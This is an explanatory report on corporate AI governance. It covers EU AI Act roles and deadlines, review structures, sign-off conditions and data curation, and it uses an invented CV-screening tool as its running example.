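# AI governance inside firms: data ownership, risk assessment and compliance automation as conditions for deployment

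## What an AI governance function does

An AI governance function is the set of people, rules and tools a firm uses to decide whether and how to build, buy, deploy and keep using an AI system. Each decision covers a particular system, put to a particular use on particular data. In a small company the function may be one lawyer with a spreadsheet, while a bank or telecoms group may have a standing committee, dedicated staff and specialised software. The work overlaps with data protection, cybersecurity and product testing, and the same people often do several of these jobs.

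Many firms now have some form of AI governance, but the share depends on what a survey asks. In spring 2024 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) reported that 77% of the organisations surveyed were working on AI governance, as were close to 90% of those already using AI. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, co-published the results. People who answer an IAPP survey also probably come from firms that care about governance, so the share among all firms is likely lower. ISACA (2026), an association of IT auditors and security specialists, surveyed over 3,400 professionals. Nine in ten said that employees at their organisation were using AI, but only 38% reported a formal AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier, and 25% had no active policy at all. The difference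 between the two surveys suggests that many firms "working on" governance don't yet have a formal policy.

### One system, from request to retirement

In an invented example, a small software firm sells a CV-screening tool to a large private employer. The tool reads applications, compares them with the job description and gives recruiters a ranked list. The seller built the ranking on top of a language model it licenses from a large AI developer.

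At the employer, the process starts when the head of recruitment asks to buy the tool and fills in a form saying what it is for and who will use it. Governance staff then add it to the AI inventory, the firm's register of its AI systems, which lists each system's purpose, owner, data, supplier and risk class. This clerical step is necessary because a firm cannot check a system it does not know it has. Staff then classify the tool by the harm its use could do and the laws that cover it. Software that ranks job applicants will be near the top of almost any scale of risk, so it gets the full set of checks, whereas a program for booking meeting rooms might be approved the same day.

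The employer holds years of old applications, and one named person is responsible for them and decides who may use them and for what, including whether the seller may see them. Firms call this person the data owner, whether or not anyone legally owns the data. Governance staff also ask the seller what data it used to train and test the tool. Then assessors work out who the tool could harm and how. It might mark down people with career gaps, or busy recruiters might stop reading applications ranked below tenth. The assessors choose safeguards, test them, and record the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

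Somebody with the authority to refuse the tool then approves it, perhaps on the condition that a recruiter must read a random sample of the low-ranked CVs every week. After launch, staff monitor the rankings, the complaints and any updates from the seller. An update can make the system rather different without changing its name, and can send it back to an earlier step. When the employer drops the tool, it cuts off the seller's access, settles what happens to the applicants' data, keeps the records that a court or regulator may ask for, and closes the inventory entry.

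The seller needs its own process, and needs it earlier, because it must know what the tool is for and what went into it before offering it to anyone. In practice, firms merge or reorder these steps. Fuelle and Sentinella describe how a central team at the payments company Mastercard screens AI projects and passes any that are potentially high-risk to a council of senior leaders, co-chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer. TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, runs outside suppliers' models on a platform it controls to keep hold of any data its staff enter.

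### Seller and employer under the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act assigns duties by role. Article 3 defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. So the seller of the CV tool is the provider and the employer is the deployer. If the employer's own engineers had built the tool for in-house use, the employer would be both.

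The underlying language model is a general-purpose AI model, which means that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build it into many different systems. Its developer is the provider of the model and has separate duties for it. The seller will depend on the developer for facts about the model that the seller cannot find out alone. Under the Act, as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the developer and the seller will have to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the seller gets.

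A firm's role can also change. If the employer used a general chatbot to rank applicants, it could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's supplier would then have to cooperate and hand over documentation, unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will presumably include this restriction in their terms.

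How heavy the duties are depends on risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview divides into four levels:

- Unacceptable risk. The Act bans nine practices outright. One is emotion recognition in the workplace, so the seller could not add a feature that reads employees' moods from their webcams.
- High risk. The Act permits these systems only under strict duties, because of their use (Annex III, which includes recruitment) or because they belong to a product that other EU law already regulates (Annex I). The Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example.
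- Limited risk. Here the duties concern openness. An employer that publishes a recruitment video with a faked likeness of its chief executive has to label it, a duty that DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (2026) singles out as directly relevant to employers.
- Minimal or no risk. A program that finds free slots for interviews carries next to no duties under the Act.

The CV tool is high-risk for both firms, but their duties differ. Before selling it, the seller must write the technical documentation, run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the tool meets the Act's requirements. The employer's duties, listed in Article 26 (European Commission edition), concern use. The employer must follow the seller's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must ensure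 that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using it and inform the seller and the authorities. It must tell workers' representatives and affected workers before it starts using the tool, and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. An applicant seriously affected by the decision may also demand a clear explanation of the tool's role in it. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian telecoms and media regulator, places the duty to explain on the deployer, here the employer.

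A certificate from the seller cannot replace the employer's own work, because the seller does not choose which recruiter monitors the rankings or how much time that person gets. The employer also relies on what the seller wrote, since the Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the brochure describes a tool for graduate office jobs and the employer uses it for warehouse applicants, the employer may learn very little from the seller's tests.

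### The timetable after July 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline, and moved it. The main dates, from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are now these:

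| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight practices; duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; member states must name authorities and set penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generative systems on sale before August 2026 |
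| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, Annex I |

Everything down to 2 December 2026 already applies, but it imposes fairly few duties for the CV tool. Neither firm may engage in a banned practice, and both must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. The Omnibus softened the literacy duty, so the firms need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. The developer of the underlying model already has its own duties. The Act does not yet oblige the seller to examine its training data for bias, or the employer to appoint a competent overseer. Data protection and anti-discrimination law continue to apply to both firms.

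The EU's lawmakers gave their reasons in the recitals to the Omnibus: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities. The standards were very late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing that its author updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. (A harmonised standard is one written at the Commission's request to support an EU law.)

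When the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, they will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. Under the recitals, what matters is when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. So a seller that delivers its first copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to new customers in 2028 and later with no conformity assessment. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so the employer's duties under Article 26 are also deferred until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private employers have no such deadline. It is hard to say how long a CV screener can go without a significant design change, because the seller will want to improve it and the model's developer may withdraw the version it runs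 on.

### Where the function came from

Banks had this kind of function first. They have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold, and in 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on controlling such models. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) said that risk arises mainly because a model may be wrong or because people may use a sound model for something it was not made for. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", which meant that informed people with some distance from the developers should criticise a model and have enough standing to get it changed. Somebody should also have the authority to restrict the model's use. Much of today's AI governance function is already in that guidance, but the regulators replaced it in April 2026. The OCC's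 *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are too new and fast-moving.

Privacy offices supplied much of the staff and many of the forms for AI governance. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has made firms record what they do with personal data and assess risky uses before they begin. The IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* cites survey results in which more than half of the respondents designing an approach to AI governance were building on a privacy programme, and over 40% were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. Mastercard's AI governance team grew out of joint work on GDPR compliance. IBM's privacy office extended its system for tracking privacy assessments to cover AI and eventually changed its name to the Office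 of Privacy and Responsible Technology. Frameworks written for AI arrived in 2023, when the US standards agency NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC issued ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems that auditors can certify firms against.

### Four senses of "prerequisite"

People who sell or practise AI governance often describe it as something a firm must have before it can deploy AI. "Must" can mean several things here. Suppose the question is whether somebody has to test the CV tool for bias before launch. The test could be:

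1. A legal prerequisite: the law requires it, and a firm that skips it risks a fine or an order to withdraw the tool.
2. A contractual prerequisite: the customer requires it, and a seller that skips it loses the sale or breaches the contract.
3. A policy prerequisite: the firm's own rules require it. The firm can also waive them, and outsiders may never find out.
4. A practical prerequisite: the tool fails without it. Nobody needs to enforce anything. The tool ranks the wrong people, and the recruiters either give up on it or, worse, don't notice.

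A customer or a firm's own policy can require a test that the law does not yet require. In December 2026, the AI Act does not yet make the bias test a legal prerequisite for the CV tool, but the employer may still demand one. Schellman, an audit firm, reports that certificates and independent assessments of governance increasingly count in customers' due diligence and tenders, although it has a commercial interest in saying so. Mastercard's council review is a policy requirement that the company set for itself. A quarter of ISACA's respondents work in organisations with no active AI policy, where this sort of prerequisite can hardly exist.

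Survey figures obscure these differences. Fuelle and Sentinella found that 30% of organisations not yet using AI were already working on AI governance. They suggest that these firms may be putting governance first, but acknowledge that the data do not show which came first among firms that have both. Even if these firms are putting governance first, the figure reflects their own choice and is no evidence that a regulator, a customer or a malfunction would have stopped them from using AI without it.

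One kind of prerequisite can turn into another. The Act requires a written agreement between the seller and its model supplier, so a legal duty also becomes a contractual one. If enough customers make the same demand, the seller will probably add it to its own policy. Practical prerequisites are different because no document can satisfy them. A seller with complete paperwork could meet the law, the contract and its own rules, and still ship a tool that ranks nurses badly because it was trained only on office jobs.

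## Who is responsible, and who can stop a release

A bias test on the CV tool is useful only if somebody can act on the result. Suppose a tester at the seller finds, two days before a customer goes live, that the tool marks down applicants with career gaps. The tester's manager may be the person who promised the launch date. Whether the launch is delayed depends on who else hears about the problem and what power they have. Firms handle this differently. "There isn't a consistent model yet," Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, said in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance*.

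### Central team, committee or embedded specialists

Some firms send every AI request to a central team. Its members see all the firm's systems, so they can apply one standard and notice when a tool they refused in one department turns up in another. The drawback is that requests can pile up. If the team can review ten requests a week and twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two a week, and after half a year a new request waits more than five weeks before its review starts. By then the people who asked have probably started without approval. Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report*, which draws on a survey of 200 technical leaders and practitioners at companies with at least 1,000 employees, argues that manual reviews and central approval boards cannot keep pace with actual use. Zapier sells software that automates work, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but a backlog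 will grow at any team that receives more requests than it can review. The obvious remedy is to approve low-risk tools quickly, such as the meeting-room program, and spend the time on higher-risk ones, such as the CV tool.

Other firms give the decision to a committee drawn from several departments, whose members can spot problems that their colleagues would miss. A lawyer knows what discrimination law requires, for example, and somebody from recruitment knows that recruiters rarely look past the first page of a ranked list. But committee members have other jobs and may meet only once a month, and when eight people approve something together, it is hard to say afterwards who was responsible. Many committees can only advise, so the head of product can release a system despite their objections.

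A third arrangement places specialists inside the product teams. A specialist who sits with the developers hears about the career gaps on the day the tester finds them, when a fix is still easy, and the team doesn't have to queue for a review. But the specialist usually works for the head of product, whose bonus may depend on the launch, so recommending against release takes some courage. Teams' standards also diverge, so that one accepts an error rate another would reject.

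Large firms tend to mix these designs. Specialists in the product teams handle routine cases and send difficult ones to a central office or a committee. This works only if someone has defined "difficult", because otherwise each product team decides which of its own projects need outside review.

### Owners, overseers and auditors

Many large firms separate the people who own a risk from those who oversee it and those who audit the whole arrangement, a scheme known as the three lines of defence. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) adapts it to AI developers. The first line is the research team, which creates and owns the risk, under a head of research who reports to the chief executive. The second line is the risk management team, possibly together with legal, security and technical safety staff, under a chief risk officer who reports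 to the board or its risk committee. The third line is internal audit, which also reports to the board.

At the company that sells the CV tool, the developers are responsible for the risk that the tool ranks people badly, because only they can change the ranking. A risk officer checks their tests and objects where necessary. An auditor later checks whether the risk officer ever objects and whether the developers then change anything. The auditor should not approve releases, because they would then be auditing their own decisions.

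Reporting lines matter because an objection has to reach somebody other than the person it is about. But boards meet only a few times a year, and a release may be days away, so a risk officer who reports to the board can in effect stop a release only if the firm's rules make it wait until somebody resolves the objection. The rules for unanswered requests matter too. If a request counts as approved after ten days without an answer, requests can be approved without review because the reviewer is overworked.

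A reviewer with a veto may block too many releases, because reviewers get blamed for harmful tools but hardly ever for useful ones that come out six months late. Letting a senior executive overrule the reviewer, in writing and under their own name, seems a fair compromise.

Who is responsible for a system, and who can stop its release, still matters when a human checks every output. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, put more weight on retaining overall accountability than on human checks. They are surely right about the CV tool, because a recruiter can disregard one bad ranking but cannot withdraw the tool.

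### Filling the AI inventory

A company can refuse only the AI systems listed in its AI inventory. In *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance*, Gu, the chief information security officer (CISO) for China at the consumer health company Haleon, says AI rarely enters a company through a well-designed process. Commercial staff want to summarise customer feedback, or lawyers want to get through contracts faster, and someone finds a tool that does it.

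Governance staff can look for such tools in several places:

- **Intake forms.** The person who wants a system describes it before buying or building it. A form yields the best information, including the purpose, but only from people who fill it in.
- **Purchasing records.** Staff search invoices, contracts and expense claims for AI suppliers. This turns up tools whose buyers skipped the form. It misses free tools, and a €20 subscription that somebody claimed as "office software".
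- **Network discovery.** Security software compares the firm's internet traffic and login records with a list of known AI services. It finds free tools as well, but shows only that someone in marketing visited a chatbot 400 times. It cannot tell whether they were polishing emails or ranking job applicants.

An employee who pastes CVs into a personal chatbot account on a private phone bypasses all of these checks. Using AI at work without approval, often called shadow AI, appears to be common. KESQ's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026) reports that 91% of executives say their organisations have such policies. The 79% in the title doesn't show how many employees work around them or how much harm results, since an executive who knows of a single case could answer yes. A survey of senior AI executives by EY (2026) also lists shadow AI among the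 growing risks and concludes that controls are not keeping pace with deployment. A ban alone probably makes shadow AI harder to detect. The platform at TELUS offers staff a choice of approved tools, which gives them much less reason to use unapproved ones.

Features that suppliers add to existing software are harder to catch. Suppose an update to the employer's applicant-tracking program adds a button marked "suggest best matches". Nobody requested it, so there is no form. The price is unchanged, so there is no new invoice, and the traffic goes to the same supplier as before. The employer now has a second CV-ranking system, with no assessment and no owner. The best defence is a contract that requires suppliers to announce new AI features in advance and leave them switched off until the customer agrees. Without such a contract, somebody has to check the release notes for new features.

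An inventory also goes out of date. Owners change jobs, pilots turn into permanent systems, and a tool that summarised CVs in March may be ranking them by June. Firms can ask each owner to confirm their entries every six months or so, and treat an entry that nobody confirms as a warning. They can also check entries when a contract comes up for renewal, since somebody then has to decide whether to keep the system.

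### What surveys show about structure

The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* contains a spring 2024 survey and seven cases that companies supplied about themselves. In the survey, the privacy department had primary responsibility for AI governance at 22% of the organisations and the legal and compliance department at another 22%, followed by IT at 17%, data governance at 10%, ethics and compliance at 6%, and security at 5%. Only 39% had a committee that dealt with AI. The most senior AI governance employee most often reported to the general counsel (23%), the chief executive (17%) or the chief information officer (14%).

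When asked what got in the way, 49% of respondents cited a poor understanding of AI, and the same share cited a poor understanding of the firm's legal obligations. Fewer, 39%, said that their organisation had not clearly defined what it expected of AI. Only 10% reported a lack of board support, so senior leaders mostly seem to approve of AI governance, but 35% said that the AI governance function lacked representation at senior levels.

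Fuelle and Sentinella suggest that privacy or ethics and compliance departments are better choices than IT to lead the work. They base this on the share of respondents who felt able to comply with the AI Act, which was 67% where privacy led, 74% where ethics and compliance led, and 36% where IT led. (AdExchanger gives 67% as the share of companies where privacy has primary responsibility, possibly by confusing the two figures.) This is weak evidence. The Act had not entered into force in spring 2024, so no regulator had yet tested that confidence. Organisations where ethics and compliance led were also much larger, averaging about 43,000 employees against 25,000 overall, and size alone could explain much of the difference. The IAPP, as an association of privacy professionals, also has an interest in the result.

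Newer figures come from IANS, a security research firm, and the recruiters Artico Search, which asked 514 CISOs who was accountable for AI governance. As Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reported, the answer changed with size:

| Annual revenue | Respondents | Most common answer | CISO's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | CISO, 26% | 26% |
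| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | Chief information officer, 38% | 11% |
| $10 billion and above | 73 | Chief AI officer or head of AI, 22% | 7% |

In each group, 15% to 19% said no single executive was accountable. The 22% for chief AI officers represents about 16 companies, so it may easily be off by several points.

Security had the lead at 5% of organisations in the IAPP survey, yet the CISO was the most common answer among smaller firms here. The surveys are up to two years apart and their questions differed, with one covering departments and the other executives. Some of the gap may also come from the respondents, who worked in privacy in one survey and security in the other. No department or job title comes near a majority in either survey. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) reports from the same research that 65% of large organisations have a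 head of AI security. That person might be responsible for protecting the CV tool from attackers but have no say in whether it treats applicants fairly.

### How Mastercard, IBM and Cohere handle a request

Mastercard's central team includes lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists. In screening projects, it concentrates on those that use personal information or could affect people, society or the company's reputation. It calls in specialists for particular risks, such as an intellectual property lawyer when the data may include someone else's work. The team and the council that reviews potentially high-risk projects then advise the department on what it must do to reduce the risks.

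Compared with Mastercard, IBM does more of the early governance work close to where people build the system. Compliance specialists in the business units help manage the assessments and controls for new AI systems. A core team of project managers and technical and legal specialists in the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology supports them. Above them, an AI Ethics Board governs the company's AI ethics policies and practices.

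Cohere develops language models and sells them to other businesses. Its Responsible Machine Learning team includes specialists in model safety, security and data preparation, as well as lawyers and policy staff. The team's product and compliance members build controls into the products. This embedded design is limited because customers can run Cohere's models on their own computers, where Cohere cannot see their data or how they use the model. A customer that adapts the model to rank CVs may introduce a new bias, so Cohere expects customers to run their own assessments.

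Fuelle and Sentinella don't report who signs at any of the three companies, or what happens to a project after a refusal. In the Mastercard case, the word "advise" leaves this unclear, since advice can be binding in practice or have little effect, depending on who gives it. The other cases are similarly unclear. At the Boston Consulting Group, a council of senior executives provides "review and guidance" for every high-risk project. The recruitment company Randstad comes closest to naming a decision-maker, with a steering committee for key decisions on AI and a separate ethics board that can take up questions on its own initiative. Randstad's history also suggests that these structures can be accidental. When the chief technology officer left, the programme slowly moved from IT to privacy and compliance.

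### Measure 8.1 and the largest developers

For the most powerful general-purpose models, the EU has set out in some detail who should answer for what. The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of harm on a very large scale, such as major accidents or help with building weapons. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary text that helps these providers demonstrate compliance, divides the work into four responsibilities. Under Measure 8.1, a provider that allocates them as follows counts as having fulfilled the measure:

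| Responsibility | Who holds it | Lighter rule for smaller firms |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight: supervising how the firm assesses and reduces systemic risks | A committee of the supervisory board, such as its risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | One member of the supervisory board |
| Ownership: managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research or head of product | None |
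| Support and monitoring: helping the owners, checking their work and conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development | At least one executive |
| Assurance: giving the supervisory board evidence that the process is adequate | For example a chief audit executive, with an internal audit function and outside help as appropriate | The supervisory board periodically assesses the process itself |

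These are roughly the three lines of defence, with the board on top. Barring the chief risk officer from also running product development addresses the conflict of interest that embedded specialists face. The Code does not repeat that bar for smaller firms, presumably because they have too few executives. Under Measure 8.2, the provider's management bodies oversee whether these people get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because nobody can test a large model without it. Under Measure 8.3, providers should promote a healthy risk culture, and the examples include not retaliating against employees who give authorities well-founded information about systemic risks.

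Phrases like "as appropriate" leave a good deal open. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, focuses on Measure 8.1 because it most needs clarification. The study interprets the measure by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a checklist for providers. It also points out that providers must describe how they allocate responsibility in their safety framework, the document that sets out how they manage systemic risk. Any vagueness in the allocation should therefore be visible there.

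Even so, Measure 8.1 gives none of the four an express power to stop a release. The provider must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim version, but this only notifies the Office and does not seek its permission. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the Code binds only its signatories and, unlike a harmonised standard, creates no presumption of conformity, so a firm that follows it does not automatically count as meeting the law. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) also warns that the Code's compliance and audit structures may clash with those a signatory already has.

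Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, objects that developers still don't have to disclose the decisions themselves, such as when to stop testing. This looks overstated for signatories, because Measure 10.1 commits them to tracking the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and showing them to the AI Office on request. But the public may never see those decisions, and companies that haven't signed have made no such commitment. The arrangement in the United States is looser. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House pledge on internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes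 the approach as self-regulatory.

### Signing off the CV tool

Someone at the seller needs to sign off that the CV tool is fit to offer for a stated purpose, and someone at the employer needs to sign off that these recruiters may use it on these applicants. Houlihan writes in *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice* that every use should have a responsible owner, a risk assessment and evidence to support the approval. For this tool, that could look like this.

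The seller's signatory should have a description of the jobs the tool is and is not meant for, test results broken down by applicant group, the facts that the underlying language model's developer has provided about it, and the draft instructions for customers. The file should also list the problems the testers found but did not fix, with the name of the person who proposes accepting each one. In a firm of twelve people, the founder may be the head of product, the chief salesperson and the signatory. Such a firm can ask an outside director or a paid adviser to countersign, which is slower and less independent than a real second line but better than nothing.

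The employer's signatory needs the seller's file and four things the seller cannot supply: the results of a trial on the employer's own past applications, the data owner's permission to use those applications, the names of the recruiters who will oversee the tool and the hours they are given to do so, and the notices to staff and applicants. There should also be a plan for incidents. Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) found that most enterprises have a sense of who owns AI risk, but few know what happens when that risk turns into an incident. For the CV tool, the plan must at least name the person who can switch it off outside working hours and explain how recruitment will continue without it.

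The evidence will often be good enough for some uses and too thin for others, and then a conditional approval makes sense. The employer's might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Condition | Who checks | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks applicants for graduate office jobs only | Governance staff, monthly | They cut off access for other jobs |
| A recruiter reads 60 random CVs a week from those ranked too low for an interview | The named overseer | If more than three deserved an interview, the rankings pause |
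| The seller gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model | The contract manager | The employer repeats its trial before using the new version |
| The approval ends after six months | The signatory | The tool goes off unless the signatory renews it |

Each condition has someone to check it and a consequence if it isn't met, because otherwise it could not be enforced. If the recruiter reads 60 low-ranked CVs in a week and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After five weeks without a mistake, or 300 CVs, the upper limit drops to about 1%, provided that neither the tool nor the mix of applicants has changed. For an employer that rejects 20,000 people a year, even 1% would mean 200 mistakes, which it may consider a lot.

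The seller can approve the tool with conditions, for example that hospitals can't use it until someone has tested it on nurses' CVs. It then has to write that limit into the contract and the instructions, because it won't be present when a customer decides whether to use the tool on nurses' CVs.

Either signatory may also refuse, and should state what evidence would change their decision so that the head of recruitment can come back with a better trial. Any appeal by the head of recruitment should go to an executive who does not run recruitment. That executive can overrule the signatory but has to sign for the residual risk personally, and the inventory entry should show both names.

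## Data ownership, provenance and curation

The employer's signatory can't approve the CV tool without the data owner's permission to use the old applications. The title "data owner" is misleading, because the person who holds it usually doesn't own the data. EU law has no general property right in data, only several narrower rights, which different people can hold over the same file.

### Who has rights in a job application

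Four bodies of law bear on a single application in the employer's archive:

- Copyright protects original writing, so the applicant probably holds the copyright in the covering letter and perhaps in parts of the CV. EU law lets firms copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has reserved that use.
- The database right protects whoever invested substantially in collecting, checking or presenting the contents of a database. A job board may hold it over its whole collection of CVs without having copyright in any of them.
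- Contracts bind whoever agreed to them. If the application came through a job board, the board's terms may let recruiters read it but forbid anyone to train software on it.
- Data protection law gives the applicant rights no matter who holds the file. The employer collected the application to fill a vacancy, and in general it may reuse it only for a compatible purpose, unless the applicant consents or a law allows more. It must also delete the file once it no longer needs it.

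The deletion rule is awkward for an employer with years of old applications. The employer should check whether it still has a reason to keep them before it considers whether the seller may use them.

Accountability for data inside a firm is separate from legal ownership. Someone must answer for the data if it leaks or causes errors in a model, whoever holds the copyright. Confusing the two is risky because a manager who is told "you own this data" may conclude that they can give it to a supplier. A data owner can only allow uses that the firm itself has a right to make.

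### What data owners and data stewards decide

A data owner is usually a senior person in the department that collects the data. The owner decides who may use the data, how long the firm keeps them and which defects are tolerable for a given use. A data steward does the daily work of keeping definitions consistent, correcting errors, recording restrictions and preparing the copy that the owner has approved. If one office records applicants who withdrew as "rejected" and another does not, the steward should find the discrepancy and fix what can be fixed. The owner then decides whether the data are good enough to test a tool that ranks applicants.

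At the employer, the obvious data owner is the head of recruitment, who knows the applications best but also asked to buy the tool. As owner, they would be granting permission to themselves, so it makes sense for the privacy officer to countersign.

Permission to use data should be specific enough for an engineer to follow, and "Approved for AI" is too vague. A specific permission might let the seller test the tool until 30 June on office-job applications from the past two years, with names removed, but forbid training on them. When staff merge datasets with different owners, the safest rule is that the merged dataset keeps every restriction on the originals. Otherwise people can avoid a restriction by copying the data into a new table.

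### Eight steps from raw files to a fixed dataset

Curation turns raw files into a dataset that suits a particular use. The seller of the CV tool needs such a dataset because it trains its own ranking component on top of the licensed language model. In this invented example, the seller starts with 68,000 applications, 48,000 from three earlier customers and 20,000 from a job board.

1. Establish the right to use the data. The customers' contracts allow training, and the seller's lawyer is satisfied that data protection law does too. The job board's terms forbid it, so the seller drops those 20,000. The record is a copy of each contract or licence, with its date and the lawyer's conclusion.
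2. Record the origin. For each file, the seller notes which customer supplied it, when, and why that customer had collected it. It is far easier to do this on arrival than two years later.
3. Select. The seller keeps applications for the kinds of jobs the tool is meant for. It writes down the selection rule and the number of files the rule removed.
4. Label. The tool needs examples of good and bad matches, and the seller uses the recruiters' past decisions to invite people to interview. The record is the labelling rule and, if people labelled files by hand, their instructions and how often they disagreed.
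5. Clean. Staff remove duplicates and unreadable files, which leaves 40,000. They also look for text that applicants have hidden in a CV to influence software, such as white letters on a white page. The record is the cleaning code and a count of what it changed.
6. Test for gaps and bias. The seller compares the make-up of the dataset with the people who will apply, and compares labels across groups. It keeps the results, including bad ones.
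7. Document. Someone writes a description that a person outside the project can understand, with the known defects and the uses to avoid.
8. Fix a version. The seller freezes the files, gives the set a number and stores a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file. Without this step, nobody can later establish which data a model learned from.

Cleaning data can make discrimination harder to detect. A careful engineer might delete dates of birth so that the tool can't discriminate by age, but the tool can still estimate age from a graduation year. Without the dates, the seller loses the easiest way to check for age bias. A better approach is to hide the dates from the ranking component and keep them separately for testing.

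Before freezing the set, the seller divides it into 32,000 applications for training, 4,000 for validation and 4,000 for testing. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, gives the legal definitions. Training data are used to fit the parameters that a system learns. Validation data are used to evaluate the trained system and tune the settings that it does not learn. Testing data are used for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. If the same person applied twice with slightly different CVs, both applications should go into the same part. Otherwise the test includes near-copies of training examples, and the tool scores better than it should.

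### Lineage and dataset documentation

Data lineage is the record of where data came from and what people and programs did to them before they reached a model. In practice, each processing program logs the versions of the data it read, the code it ran and the data it produced. Staff can link these entries to trace data from source to model or back.

Tracing backwards helps when something goes wrong. If the tool marks down applicants from one region, the engineers can follow its training set back to the customer who supplied those applications and perhaps find that one office rejected nearly everyone. Tracing forwards matters when a source becomes unusable, for example because an applicant validly demands erasure or one of the three customers proves to have had no right to share its files. The seller can use good lineage records to identify every dataset and model that drew on that source.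 Deleting the files doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them, so the seller may have to retrain the affected models.

Logs don't record why people made their choices, so firms also need documentation for human readers. The best-known format is the "datasheet", which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 by analogy with the sheets that accompany electronic components. It is a list of questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected and processed it, what it should not be used for and who maintains it. Annex IV of the AI Act, which sets out the required technical documentation, borrows the term. It requires datasheets, where relevant, covering the provenance, scope and main characteristics of the training data, and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned them.

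A datasheet goes wrong when somebody writes it from memory at the end. The seller's steward can avoid this by filling in each answer when the step it describes happens, which probably takes a few hours in total.

### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 is the AI Act's rule on data for high-risk systems, and it will bind the seller from December 2027. Its second paragraph lists eight matters that a provider's data practices must cover:

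| Article 10(2) | What the practices must cover | In the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Relevant design choices | Ranking applicants by their predicted chance of an interview |
| (b) | How the provider collected the data, their origin and, for personal data, the original purpose | Three customers' files, collected to fill vacancies |
| (c) | Preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and updating | Interview labels, removal of duplicates |
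| (d) | Assumptions about what the data measure | That an invitation to interview shows suitability |
| (e) | Availability, quantity and suitability of the data needed | Whether the set has enough CVs for each kind of job |
| (f) | Possible biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination | Labels and pass rates by age group |
| (g) | Measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases | Better labels, more CVs from a neglected group |
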